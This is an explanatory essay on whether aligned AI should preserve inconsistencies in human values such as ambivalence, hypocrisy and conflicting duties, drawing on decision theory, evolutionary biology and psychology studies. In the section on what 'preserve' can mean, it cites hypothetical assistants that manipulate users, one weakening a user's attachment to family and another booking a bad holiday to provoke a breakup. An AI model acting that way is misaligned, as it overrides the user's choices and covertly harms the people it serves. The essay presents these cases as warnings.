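# Should aligned AI preserve the useful inconsistencies in human values?

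## What is an inconsistency in values, and what would preserving it mean?

People's values are often inconsistent. A person can love and hate the same thing, preach a rule and break it, or owe the same evening to two people. How an AI system should handle these inconsistencies is a question for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on what the people they serve want or value. Several alignment methods assume that human values are consistent, or produce values that are. Psychologists and evolutionary theorists have gathered evidence that some inconsistencies help people or the groups they live in. An AI that removed inconsistencies could destroy something useful if that evidence is good, but if it is poor, an AI that preserved them could leave people stuck with mistakes it might have helped them outgrow.

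Ruth, an invented but ordinary person, works nights as a hospital pharmacist. She loves the work but dreads the shifts so much that she has drafted two resignation letters. At home she bans phones at dinner but reads her own messages under the table. Her father lives alone and sometimes falls, and she has promised to come whenever he calls. She has also promised her daughter that she will be at the school play on Thursday, but her father calls at six that day.

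### Three kinds of inconsistency

Ruth is ambivalent about her job, meaning that she holds strong positive and strong negative evaluations of it at the same time. An indifferent colleague holds neither. The psychologists Schneider and Schwarz, in *Mixed feelings*, warn that observers often mistake ambivalence for neutrality because the two look alike on a single scale from bad to good, where Ruth and her colleague would both tick the middle. If a researcher instead asks how good the job is and then how bad it is, each from 0 to 5, Ruth might answer 5 and 5 and the colleague 0 and 0. Researchers can also ask people how torn they feel. In *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, Cavazza, Pillaud and Butera (2019) distinguish "felt" ambivalence, which people report directly, from "potential" ambivalence, which researchers infer indirectly. Someone may well score high on potential ambivalence without being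 troubled by it.

The phone rule makes Ruth a hypocrite, meaning someone who professes or enforces a standard she does not meet. Bartel (2019), in *Hypocrisy as Either Deception or Akrasia*, starts from the conditions that a person professes a moral belief and that she acts against it or would do so. The words "or would do so" cover a man who preaches giving to every homeless person he meets and would refuse if one asked him, but lives in a rich town where nobody does. Bartel then distinguishes deceptive hypocrites, who do not hold the belief they profess, from akratic hypocrites, who hold it but fail to live up to it (akrasia is Greek for weakness of will).

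A person can be weak-willed without being a hypocrite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* gives the traditional definition as acting freely and intentionally against one's better judgment, which doesn't require having preached anything. Ruth is weak-willed in this sense when she eats a third biscuit after judging it better to stop, but she isn't a hypocrite. Acting against a professed standard out of ignorance isn't hypocrisy either. Bartel's example is a person who condemns alcohol but drinks wine with dinner because he never learned that wine is alcoholic. Someone who has really changed their mind isn't a hypocrite either, since they no longer profess the old standard.

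Ordinary use of the word "hypocrite" doesn't closely follow the philosophers' definition. Alicke, Gordon and Rose (2012), in *Hypocrisy*, gave short stories to 959 psychology students and asked whether the character was a hypocrite. Many students didn't require deceit. When a parent forbade his son drugs and openly admitted that he used to take them, 57% called him a hypocrite, compared with 69% when he lied about his past. Judgments of single lapses varied. Only 12% called an anti-drug campaigner with a severe back injury a hypocrite for giving in to painkillers once, but 83% said the same of a priest who preached against adultery and slept with a married woman once. For a campaigner who was in no chronic pain and took painkillers repeatedly because she liked the feeling, the figure was 92%. Changing one's mind also mattered less than the philosophers' definition would suggest. When a woman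 who had promised to stay celibate until marriage decided that premarital sex was not wrong after all, 38% still called her a hypocrite, compared with 48% when she gave in to desire, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The participants were students at one American university judging invented characters, and the researchers did not correct for their many comparisons, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, people clearly use the same word for liars, for the weak-willed and sometimes for those who have changed their minds. A benefit that a study finds for one of these groups may not extend to the others.

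Ruth's Thursday evening is an example of conflict between commitments, obligations or attachments that a person endorses but cannot always honour together. The hardest of these conflicts are moral dilemmas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes them as cases in which a person ought to do each of two things and can do either, but cannot do both, and neither duty overrides the other. In Jean-Paul Sartre's standard example, a student in wartime France is torn between staying with his mother, whose one consolation he is, and leaving to fight the army that killed his brother. Some readers think the student is torn only because he does not know whether he would make any difference to the war. Ignorance does not explain Ruth's conflict, because she knows what will be lost with either choice. Her conflict also differs from weakness of will, which she would show if she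 stayed on the sofa out of tiredness, and it would end if she decided that she owed her father nothing.

### Coherence and the money pump

"Inconsistent" has a stricter meaning in decision theory, and most of the technical argument about AI and human values depends on that meaning. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, defines values as systematic preferences, the criteria by which people judge some options better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a comparison that somebody makes. Ruth makes one when she prefers tea to coffee. Theorists usually define the word so that nobody can prefer tea to coffee and coffee to tea at once, and they then add two conditions.

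Transitivity holds when a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Completeness holds when, for any two options, the person prefers one or finds the two exactly equal in value. Someone who meets both conditions over a finite list of options has preferences that a utility function can describe: a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that the preferred outcome always has the higher number. Coherence, from here on, means the property of preferences that fit together well enough for one utility function to describe them. (When outcomes are uncertain, theorists need two further conditions, independence and continuity, to get a function whose average they can use to rank gambles.)

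A person can easily fail transitivity without being foolish. Suppose Ruth is choosing among three posts and follows the seemingly sensible rule of preferring whichever post is better on at least two of three criteria.

| Post | Pay | Hours | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | worst | middling |
| B | middling | best | worst |
| C | worst | middling | best |

A beats B on pay and interest, B beats C on pay and hours, and C beats A on hours and interest. Ruth therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function can describe these preferences, because it would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

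Such a cycle can cost money. Say Ruth holds post A, and an agency will arrange any swap for a fee of 1. She prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B, so she pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She is now back at A and 3 poorer, and the agency can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the example of a dean who extracts three $20 bribes from a new professor by offering one contract after another until the first comes round again. The pump works only if Ruth can trade the posts against money and, however much she has already paid, still finds each swap worth some further sum. Philosophers dispute whether the danger obliges anyone to be coherent, partly because a person who foresees the whole series can refuse a swap.

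Failures of completeness can be harder to notice. Ruth may have no answer when asked whether it is worse to break her word to her father or to her daughter. This is different from finding the two equally bad. If she found them exactly equal, a free taxi to the play would be enough to make her choose the play, but if she has no ranking, the taxi changes nothing. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences classifies such gaps by how they could be resolved. Some can be resolved in exactly one way once the person thinks harder or learns more, some could be resolved in several ways, and some never can be, as perhaps when a person must compare the destruction of the pyramids with the extinction of the giant panda. Only the first kind seems like a gap an AI could fill for Ruth without putting something of its own into the answer.

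### Which inconsistencies break a condition?

None of Ruth's three inconsistencies has to break either condition. Her ambivalence involves what philosophers call partial preferences, which compare options in one respect only, such as interest or sleep. She can be sharply divided about those and still have a complete and transitive overall ranking that puts her present job just above leaving it. Ambivalence isn't itself incoherence, but it often leads to it, because combining partial preferences can produce an incoherent ranking. Steedman and Krause proved in 1986, as the same encyclopedia entry reports, that no rule for combining them can meet four plausible-looking conditions and also guarantee a complete and transitive result. Ruth's two-counts-out-of-three rule seems reasonable but doesn't guarantee one.

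Hypocrisy is even less like a failure of transitivity or completeness. Those conditions concern how a person ranks options, whereas a hypocrite's words conflict with her conduct. A cynic who wants both money and a reputation for honesty can have fully coherent preferences, and he lies because lying serves them. The akratic hypocrite is harder to classify. Ruth's behaviour suggests that she prefers to look at her phone, while her sincere judgment suggests that she prefers to leave it alone. Either reading may be coherent by itself. They contradict each other only if a theorist counts both as her preferences, which is as much a choice about measurement as a discovery about Ruth.

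A conflict of duties need not involve a cycle either. Ruth may always put a fall before a play, in which case her ranking is clear and she only regrets missing the play. Or she may have no ranking, which makes her preferences incomplete but not intransitive. The conflict is also not a logical contradiction. The philosopher Ruth Marcus proposed calling a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. The two promises pass this test because in some possible world the father never falls on the night of a play.

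Ruth ought to go to her father and ought to go to the play, but she cannot do both. Deriving a contradiction from this requires further principles. Suppose that anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both together, and that "ought" implies "can". Then Ruth ought to do both, so she can do both, which contradicts the fact that she cannot. Bernard Williams took such cases to refute the first principle, and E. J. Lemmon took them to refute the second. Opponents of dilemmas keep both principles and say that Ruth's real duty was only ever to do one or the other. People who call conflicting commitments irrational therefore rely on a disputed principle, and they should say which one.

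### Four things "preserve" can mean

An AI is aligned with somebody, so it matters what that person is like. In *The self-unalignment problem* (2023), Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar describe a person as a set of parts with different goals, a shared model of the world, and a mechanism that turns those goals into action. "What Ruth wants" could then mean the action she takes, what the separate parts want, or the action a better mechanism would have produced. An AI that judged by her conduct would conclude that she wants her job, while one that judged by her letters of resignation might start looking for another. Engineers often settle this question through their choice of method. A reward model, for instance, learns from human comparisons to give each AI answer a single score. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a theoretical method that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, would have AI follow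 what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together.

"Preserving" an inconsistency can mean more than one thing. It can mean that the AI has the inconsistency itself. Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues defend something like this for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*. They distinguish six notions of moral consistency, offer cases against each in which inconsistency is desirable, and conclude that a model may depart from consistency when it has recognizable reasons and makes them transparent. This may not help Ruth with her own conflicts, because a chatbot with the same conflicts might persuade her to resign one day and to stay the next.

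Preserving an inconsistency can also mean that the AI represents it accurately without sharing it. If an assistant records Ruth's view of her job as 0 on a scale from −5 to 5, it loses the fact that she feels strongly both ways, which it would keep by recording both a 5 for and a 5 against. Kulveit and Hadshar doubt that bigger models will do this automatically, because what is easy to represent may shape what a system learns about a person.

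The AI could also act without first resolving the conflict. On Thursday it might find a neighbour to sit with Ruth's father until the play ends, which requires no view on whether fathers outrank daughters. People do this all the time. Someone who knows which of five things she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four. But if no neighbour answers and the AI can book only one taxi, its booking settles the conflict for that evening, whatever its designers intended.

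Lastly, the AI can refrain from pressing people to resolve their conflicts. Kulveit and Hadshar give two examples of assistants that do press. In one, a user asks to be made more productive at work, and the assistant tries to weaken his interest in friends, family, sport and art. In the other, a user asks for a holiday destination for himself and his partner. The assistant works out that after years of reflection he would leave the partner, so it books somewhere horrible to bring on the breakup. This second assistant may have represented its user's mixed feelings perfectly. An accurate representation doesn't stop an AI from pressing the user to resolve such feelings, and it may even make the pressure more effective.

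An AI with fully coherent preferences could still describe Ruth's conflicts accurately, work around them and leave them alone, provided its utility function gave weight to doing so. Arguments that a capable AI must be coherent therefore do not show that it must make people coherent. They are directly relevant only to proposals to build the inconsistency into the AI itself.

### Useful to whom?

A trait has a function when one of its effects benefits someone, so calling an inconsistency "useful" requires saying whom it benefits. Evolutionary arguments often treat genes as the beneficiary. Heylighen describes evolved values as stand-ins for natural selection: a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. These stand-ins work locally and on different timescales, and on his account nothing combines them into one utility function, which would help explain why human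 motives conflict. But they track survival and reproduction, so they can work against the person who has them. Ruth's taste for sugar, which led her ancestors to ripe fruit, now leads her to biscuits. Heylighen traces the human appetite for wealth, power and status to competition that also arose from natural selection, and pursuing them has helped many people spread their genes while making their own lives worse.

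Ambivalence can also benefit a person without benefiting those around her. Schneider and Schwarz report that it can soften a person's disappointment when an uncertain hope fails. They also report that people sometimes exaggerate their ambivalence on controversial topics to make a good impression. This benefits the speaker but misleads her listeners about what she thinks.

Hypocrisy may benefit a group even though the hypocrite is dodging work. *On the Role of Hypocrisy in Escaping the Tragedy of the Commons* (Korman and Vacus, 2021) presents a mathematical model of people who can contribute to a common good, openly refuse, or act as hypocrites, who look cooperative but hardly contribute. In the model, hypocrisy can help cooperation emerge even when social pressure on everyone is mild, provided the pressure on hypocrites is neither too low nor too high. Real groups may not behave this way,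 but the model shows how the same behaviour can be a vice in one person and still benefit many.

An AI that serves Ruth has a reason to protect a conflict in her values if the conflict helps her, but not merely because it once helped her ancestors reproduce. If the conflict benefits her family or her hospital but makes her worse off, the AI can't decide based only on what the people it serves want, because they want different things.

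## Why would evolution produce minds with conflicting motives?

Ruth's motives conflict, even though one might expect natural selection, which favours traits that help animals leave descendants, to produce motives that work together. Biologists and psychologists have proposed several explanations, which could all be partly true. The explanations differ over whether the conflict benefits Ruth, some of her genes, or nobody.

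### Many partial guides

Heylighen describes stand-ins for natural selection, such as the distaste for bitter berries, which the psychologist Donald Campbell called "vicarious selectors." Pain is another. The ability to picture the pain of stepping into a thorn bush evolved later and helps us avoid harm further in advance. Every selector has loopholes. Sweetness usually marks good food, but some sweet fruit is poisonous. Evolution dealt with these by adding more selectors, so humans now have a hierarchy of them, from hormones to social norms.

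These guides often conflict, and Heylighen calls the inconsistency "not a bug, but a feature". A hungry person eats without restraint, then remembers when she is less hungry that she wants to lose weight. An animal's appetite outweighs its fear as it approaches food, until it hears a twig crack and the fear becomes stronger. Heylighen thinks competing guides make animals adaptable in this way and also keep them from extremes, since when one guide pushes too strongly in one direction, another counteracts it.

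He offers no data for this, and his examples don't quite support it. An animal with a single utility function would also run when the twig cracked, because the sound makes it more likely that an enemy is near. Wanting food more when hungry isn't a contradiction either. His argument from computation is better. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces some 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, and life has more options than chess. No animal could score every possible future and pick the best, so it needs quick guides that each respond to part of the situation. That is a good reason for a mind to contain many guides, but the clashes between them may be only a side effect of deciding quickly.

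Conflicting motives can still produce coherent choices. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* describes a study in which people were given 21 scenarios and picked the solutions that felt most right. Picks counted as a violation when they contradicted each other, directly or through a chain of other picks. Although each participant could have committed up to 152 violations, the researchers concluded that people's judgments were coherent and struck a balance between conflicting moral values.

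### Choosing in a circle

Ruth's circular preferences among three posts let an agency take her money. Yet McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, showed mathematically that an animal may have circular preferences while maximising its long-term rate of energy gain. In their model, foods appear and vanish by chance. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the model assumes that what is available now is a clue to what will be available soon, and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle.

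A simpler case with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a bird has two minutes left before dark. A nut is worth 8 units of energy but takes both minutes to open. An insect is worth 6 and takes one minute, but it flies away unless the bird catches it at once. Berries are worth 5 per minute and stay where they are.

| Foods on offer | Total if the bird starts with the first | Total if it starts with the second | Best start |
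|---|---|---|---|
| Nut, insect | 8 | 6 (then nothing) | Nut |
| Insect, berries | 11 (6, then 5) | 10 (5, then 5) | Insect |
| Berries, nut | 10 (5, then 5) | 8 | Berries |

The bird should take the nut over the insect, the insect over the berries and the berries over the nut. A bird with a fixed ranking of the three foods would get at least one of these choices wrong and go to sleep hungrier. The bird's best choices also break another standard rule of rational choice, that adding an option shouldn't change which of the others is better. If only a nut and an insect are available, the bird should take the nut. If berries are available too, it should start with the insect, because it can then spend the second minute eating berries. The University of Bristol gives the human example of a small developer who renovates one house at a time. She may rightly switch her preference between two houses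 when a third is available, because the houses take different times to finish.

The economist Herbert Gintis told Nature News, in *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), that choices like the bird's only seem to break the rules, because there are more than three options. The example supports this. The bird is choosing between plans, and their totals (11 for insect then berries, 10 for berries twice, 8 for the nut, 6 for the insect alone) form a transitive ranking. Nobody could run a money pump on a bird that judged its prospects by these totals. The model therefore supports caution about diagnosing incoherence from a list of someone's choices, because an observer who saw only the first bites and "corrected" them into a fixed ranking would leave the bird with less food.

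Some animals choose inconsistently. Bateson (2002) cites experiments in which grey jays and honeybees broke transitivity when choosing between foods that differed in two respects, and another in which adding a third flower made hummingbirds more willing to take a risk. But consistent choice is also common. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* lists examples from primates to slime moulds, including male fruit flies whose choices among females from ten inbred strains formed a single ranking. The stakes may matter too. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports that monkeys chose more consistently when hungry. When one monkey, Ada, was full, her choices formed several cycles, perhaps because she did not care much which food she got.

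### Conflict between genes

The explanations so far treat the animal as having a single set of interests. The evolutionary biologist David Haig argues that selection can favour opposite effects in different genes within the same body.

Suppose a woman has children with two men, and one child can give up 1 unit of milk so that a half-sibling gains 3 units of benefit. A gene copy the child inherited from its mother has a one-in-two chance of also being in the half-sibling. Sharing therefore gains copies of that gene 1.5 units on average for the 1 they lose, so selection on maternal copies favours sharing. The copy from the child's father isn't in the half-sibling (unless the two fathers are related), so selection on paternal copies favours keeping the milk. This difference can only affect the child if a gene behaves differently depending on which parent it came from. Some genes do, because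 chemical marks silence one parent's copy, a process called genomic imprinting.

The best-known evidence comes from growth in the womb. In mouse fetuses, the father's copy of one gene produces a growth factor that makes the fetus grow larger and take more from the mother. The mother's copy of another gene produces a receptor that removes this growth factor. Haig's theory explains this pattern well, because a mother's genes are equally likely to be in any of her offspring, while a father's may be in only one litter.

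Haig has suggested that similar contests could contribute to the conflicts people feel, since some imprinted genes are active in the brain. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence about growth, and findings in mouse fetuses are far from explaining why Ruth is torn between her father and her daughter. Even if Haig is right about some human motives, the conflict may occur within Ruth without benefiting her.

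### Deceiving oneself to persuade others

In 1976 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. Lying takes effort, because the liar has to keep track of both the truth and the story, and the strain may show. Someone who believes the story avoids both problems. In 2011 Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel developed the theory, arguing that self-deceivers needn't know the truth deep down, because they can fool themselves by failing to take in unflattering information. The theory could help explain sincere hypocrites. Ruth may state her phone rule more convincingly if she believes she pays attention at dinner.

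Scientific American's *Living a Lie* describes an experiment in which Trivers, von Hippel and their colleagues asked 306 people to write persuasive speeches about a fictional man called Mark. The writers first watched videos of him doing good and bad things, such as returning a wallet or punching a friend, and could stop when they liked. Among those paid to make Mark seem likable, people who saw the flattering videos first stopped watching sooner. They also came to think better of him, and other participants found their speeches more convincing.

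Beliefs about oneself are closer to the theory's main subject. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) gave 288 people in Munich an intelligence test in groups of four. They told half of the participants that they could soon earn 15 euros by convincing an interviewer, face to face, that they had scored in the top two of their group. Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated the probability that they were in the top two, with payments that rewarded honest answers. Since half of each group must be in the top two, the average answer should have been 50%. It was 57.8% among those who knew nothing of the interviews and 62.0% among those who expected them. The prospect of persuading someone thus raised overconfidence by about half, from 7.8 to 12 percentage points. The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), but a second experiment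 with 400 people found a gap of about 5 points after adjusting for test scores.

Schwardmann and van der Weele also tested whether confidence persuades. Confident people may be persuasive because they are able or charming, so the researchers used chance to vary confidence. They showed each participant a coloured ball that correctly indicated, three times in four, whether that person was in the top two. Among people with the same true result, chance alone decided who got good news. In the interviews, each contestant said one sentence stating how likely they were to be in the top two. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the interviewers' estimates by about 0.3 points. Part of this effect came from the higher numbers that confident contestants stated, and part seems to have come from how they looked and sounded.

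Trained listeners may be harder to fool. In a third of the sessions, the interviewers had a three-minute lesson in spotting lies, and they seemed to respond to contestants' ability rather than their confidence. But by chance, very few contestants in those sessions had received misleading news, so the comparison is unreliable. In the 400-person experiment, contestants who had known about the interviews from the start did no better in them than those who learned of them later, apparently because the latecomers' confidence quickly caught up. The studies therefore support two steps in Trivers's argument, that an incentive to persuade raises confidence and that confidence persuades. They don't directly show that people benefited from the extra confidence they gave themselves.

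In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) gave 600 people an online general-knowledge test of 30 questions. Half first wrote an essay to convince readers that they had done well and then estimated their own scores, while the other half estimated first. Relative to true scores, the essay-first group's estimates were 0.82 questions higher than the other group's. Calling this overconfidence is slightly misleading, because both groups underestimated their scores on average and the essay-first group just did so by less. However, both groups overestimated how they ranked against other people, and the essay-first group did so by more.

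Some participants could choose ten questions and learn whether they had answered them correctly. Online, those about to write an essay chose questions of which they had answered 80% correctly, compared with 67% for those about to estimate their scores. This gap came almost entirely from the estimators, who checked their harder questions. The essay writers' choices matched their overall performance, so they did not seem to be seeking flattery. When this part was repeated with 100 students in a laboratory, however, the essay writers favoured questions that made them look good.

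In the laboratory, each extra question that writers believed they had got right raised readers' guesses by about half a question. The effect was not significant online, but it was when the researchers pooled the two datasets. The calculation assumes that doing the essay first affected readers only through the writer's confidence, which Soldà and colleagues call restrictive. Another problem is that the essay writers estimated their scores after writing, so they may have talked themselves into higher estimates by arguing for them. The Munich result doesn't have this weakness, because participants there stated their beliefs before the interviews.

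Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that overconfidence may backfire in the long run. A one-sentence interview can't test that. Von Hippel and other colleagues followed almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys for two years and found that boys who were overconfident about their athletic ability became more popular. Overconfidence about intelligence had no such effect, and neither kind predicted better mental health or performance. But an employer or a spouse has much longer than two years to notice that someone is overconfident.

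Mercier also objects to the term "self-deception", because no part of a person deliberately fools another part that is the "self". The psychologist Robert Kurzban objects on similar grounds. He thinks the mind is modular, made up of many specialised systems that don't share all their information, so one can hold a flattering belief for public use while another holds an accurate belief that guides action. Schwardmann and van der Weele answer that they mean the term as a metaphor. The disagreement still matters for hypocrisy, because if Kurzban is right, the system that makes Ruth condemn phones at dinner may never have received information from the system that makes her reach for hers, and she can contradict herself without having deceived anyone. None of these experiments distinguishes between the two accounts of hypocrisy, because they measured beliefs about test scores and about Mark, not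 the standards people profess.

### From origin to benefit

A conflict between motives can evolve even if it benefits nobody. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that, at one particular combination of doses, tiny worms preferred one smell to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The paper traces this circular preference to the workings of single sensory neurons. The preference looks like a by-product of a simple sense of smell that is good enough for finding food most of the time.

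One way to tell whether a bias is an adaptation or a by-product is to compare species. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, warn that finding one plausible benefit does not rule out other explanations, and they ask for theories that make testable predictions. For instance, if a bias evolved to cope with changing conditions, it should be stronger in nectar-feeders, whose food comes and goes, than in animals that graze on grass. Biologists already know that honeybees and starlings respond to a reward differently depending on whether earlier rewards were better or worse, while goldfish and pigeons seem not to. But such comparisons need good data on many species in the wild. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* leaves it to future studies to find out whether the biases it examined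 operate in wild populations and affect fitness.

A trait may also have been useful only in surroundings that have since changed. Houston, McNamara and Steer argue in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* that several rules can work well where they evolved but perform very differently somewhere new. The bird with two minutes left does well to choose berries over a nut. If an experimenter cages it and allows it only one item, the same habit gets it 5 units instead of 8.

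Starlings make a real mistake of this kind. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) let starlings choose between options with different chances of food. The birds came to prefer the option with the lower chance if they learned straight after choosing it whether food was coming, even though they couldn't use the information. The preference disappeared when the information came only just before the outcome. In the wild, early information is often valuable, because a predator that knows its prey has escaped can hunt something else. The starlings' preference therefore makes sense as an adaptation, even though it got them less food in the laboratory.

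Adaptations can also harm the people who have them, even in the surroundings they evolved for. Overconfidence may have spread because it won allies and mates, but Schwardmann and van der Weele cite evidence that it leads traders to lose money and entrepreneurs to back poor projects. If employers hire confident people over able ones, it harms others as well. Selection will still favour such a trait if people who have it leave more descendants on balance, however they feel about the result.

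## Does ambivalence help people judge and decide?

Psychologists long treated ambivalence as a weakness. They found that ambivalent attitudes change easily, predict behaviour poorly and often feel unpleasant. More recently, some researchers have reported that mixed feelings can improve judgment and help negotiators. In some of their studies, they induced mixed feelings, so they could test whether those feelings caused the benefits. In others, they only compared people who already differed in how ambivalent they were.

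### Measuring mixed feelings

Since a single scale gives Ruth and her indifferent colleague the same middle mark, psychologists combine separate positive (P) and negative (N) ratings into one number, often with the Griffin index:

ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The index rises with the average strength of the two ratings and falls with the gap between them. With ratings from 0 to 5, the index works out as follows.

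| Person | P | N | Likely mark on a single scale | Griffin index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5 | 5 | middle | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Indifferent colleague | 0 | 0 | middle | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Colleague who simply loves the job | 5 | 0 | top | 2.5 − 5 = −2.5 |

The index can miss mild mixed feelings, since someone who answers 3 and 1 also scores 0. But it picks up differences that a single scale misses. Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Let's not be indifferent about robots*, asked 45 people, nearly all students, about robots and staplers. On a single scale from 1 to 9, robots averaged 5.89 and staplers 5.80. On the Griffin index, robots scored 4.31 and staplers 2.34, and when they asked people how torn they felt, the gap was larger (5.70 against 2.99).

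People who score high on the index usually also feel torn. The correlation was 0.70 in data from 1,702 people that Siev and Petty (2024) analysed in *Ambivalent attitudes promote support for extreme political actions*. But people can also hold mixed views without feeling torn. In *Individual differences in feelings of certainty surrounding mixed emotions*, Vaccaro, Shakthivel and colleagues cite studies in which people were confident that a mixed view was the right one, especially about morally complex situations. They found a different kind of doubt in their own sample of 140 people: the stronger people's mixed emotions were, the less sure they were of what they were feeling.

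### Better estimates, fairer judgments

The most direct evidence that ambivalence improves judgment comes from experiments by Rees and colleagues in 2013. The researchers made some people feel happy, some sad, and some both. *The Impact of Mixed Emotions on Judgements* (Hostler and Berrios, 2020) reports that the mixed group made more accurate weather forecasts and general-knowledge estimates than the other two, and made more use of other information to improve their answers. Because the researchers created the moods, the moods probably caused the difference. But a comparison with happy and sad people can't show whether mixed feelings improved the estimates or strong single emotions made them worse. The moods also had nothing to do with the questions, so the experiments don't show that Ruth's mixed feelings about her job would help her decide whether to resign.

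Schneider, Novin and colleagues (2021), in *Benefits of being ambivalent*, found that people who were generally more ambivalent showed less of two common biases. One is the tendency to explain what people do by their character and overlook their situation, as when a customer decides that a hurried pharmacist is rude. The other is the tendency to take credit for one's successes and blame circumstances for one's failures.

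This finding is only a correlation. Iris Schneider told PsyPost, in *New psychology research indicates that ambivalent people make less biased judgments* (2021), that trait ambivalence probably influenced the judgments rather than the reverse, because personality traits are fairly stable. That is plausible, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. For example, a habit of looking for the other side of a question may produce both mixed feelings and fairer judgments. Schneider asked for more experiments.

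The follow-up work has had mixed results. In several studies for a doctoral dissertation, Jana-Maria Hohnsbehn found that people who tend to be ambivalent were less inclined to seek information that supported their existing beliefs. She then tracked how people gathered information before a decision, and the predictions she had registered in advance failed. She found hints of an effect only in exploratory analyses, which are more likely to turn up chance patterns.

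Another possible benefit is that ambivalent people take criticism better. Rothman, Vitriol and Moskowitz (2022), in *Internal conflict and prejudice-regulation*, gave 507 white Americans a test that supposedly measured unconscious racial bias. They told a randomly chosen group that the test had shown them to be biased, and told the others nothing. Everyone then rated their current emotions, which the researchers used to calculate the Griffin index of ambivalence, and rated the test's validity and credibility. Being told they were biased made people more dismissive of the test, by about 39 points on a 100-point scale for those low in ambivalence and 25 points for those high in it.

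The researchers randomly assigned who received the feedback, but they couldn't assign who was ambivalent. They also measured emotions after giving the feedback, and the negative emotions included "guilty". Someone who believed the feedback may have felt guilty because of it and so scored as more ambivalent. Among people who got the feedback, going from the lowest to the highest level of negative emotion was associated with a 20-point drop in defensiveness, almost as large as the 24-point drop for ambivalence. When the researchers tested in one analysis whether positive emotion, negative emotion and ambivalence each changed the effect of the feedback, none of the three interactions was significant. They had expected this because the ambivalence index is calculated from the two emotion scores, but it means that the data can't separate the effect of mixed emotions from the effects of positive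 and negative emotion individually.

A bigger problem with calling this result a benefit is that the feedback was fake and not based on the test scores. The people who dismissed it were right to, even if for bad reasons, and the less defensive people were more easily taken in. Rothman and colleagues based their prediction on earlier findings that ambivalent people respond more strongly to whatever information is present in a situation. That helps when the information is good, as other people's advice may have been in the estimation experiments, but it also makes ambivalent people easier to mislead.

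### Is it the feeling or the second look?

Rothman and colleagues think that mixed feelings make people more flexible, so that they take in more information and weigh it from several sides. If so, other ways of prompting people to do this might work as well. Hostler and Berrios cite evidence that considering a decision from different perspectives by itself reduces bias and improves accuracy. Rothman and colleagues also describe experiments that suggest people can search more widely without noticing that they are torn. People who had conflicting goals without being aware of it opened more boxes of information before making a choice, and when testing a guess about someone's character, they looked for evidence against it as well as for it.

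Feeling torn doesn't guarantee careful thought either. In one of Siev and Petty's studies, with 244 participants, people who were more ambivalent about their political views tended to enjoy thinking slightly less (a correlation of −0.21). Their scores on a standard test of reflective thinking were about the same as everyone else's.

What a person does with the feeling may matter more. The British Psychological Society's *What does an ambivalent mood do to your problem-solving skills?* describes research by Guarana and Hernandez, who gave people in an ambivalent mood a problem about a drug trial. Participants who were prompted to link their feelings to the problem were quicker to see words related to it in word fragments, and those who produced more of these words were more likely to have solved the problem correctly. This pattern appeared only in people with low self-control, who tend to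 avoid difficult issues.

An experiment could settle the question by creating mixed feelings in half of its participants and, separately, asking half of them to list the considerations on both sides. If the participants who made lists did equally well with and without the mixed feelings, Ruth could get the benefit by writing down what she would gain and lose by resigning, without having to go on dreading her shifts.

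### How other people respond

Several of the reported benefits depend on looking ambivalent to other people. Pillaud, Cavazza and Butera (2018), in *The Social Utility of Ambivalence*, showed participants three completed questionnaires on a topic, supposedly from earlier participants. One person had answered consistently in favour and another consistently against. The third strongly agreed with four statements and strongly disagreed with the other four. Participants rated how competent and how likeable each person seemed, from 1 to 7. Across four experiments, with 35 to 65 people in each analysis, the competence ratings were as follows:

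| Topic | In favour | Ambivalent | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.00 | 4.31 | 3.75 |
| Death penalty | 3.56 | 3.96 | 3.76 |
| Organic products | 4.28 | 3.57 | 3.12 |
| Recycling | 4.68 | 3.79 | 2.75 |

Ambivalence made people look more competent on the two topics that Swiss students considered controversial, though by at most 0.6 points. It made them look less competent than supporters on the two topics where most people agreed. The ambivalent person was never the most likeable. On immigration, for instance, the supporter scored 4.40 and the ambivalent person 4.10.

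The researchers chose the questionnaires, so the questionnaires' contents caused the difference in ratings. But the two results on controversial topics only just reached significance (p = 0.031 and 0.033), although a pooled analysis of all four experiments supported them. They also concern reputation, and the researchers did not measure whether ambivalent people knew more about immigration. A speaker who faked mixed feelings would have earned the same ratings.

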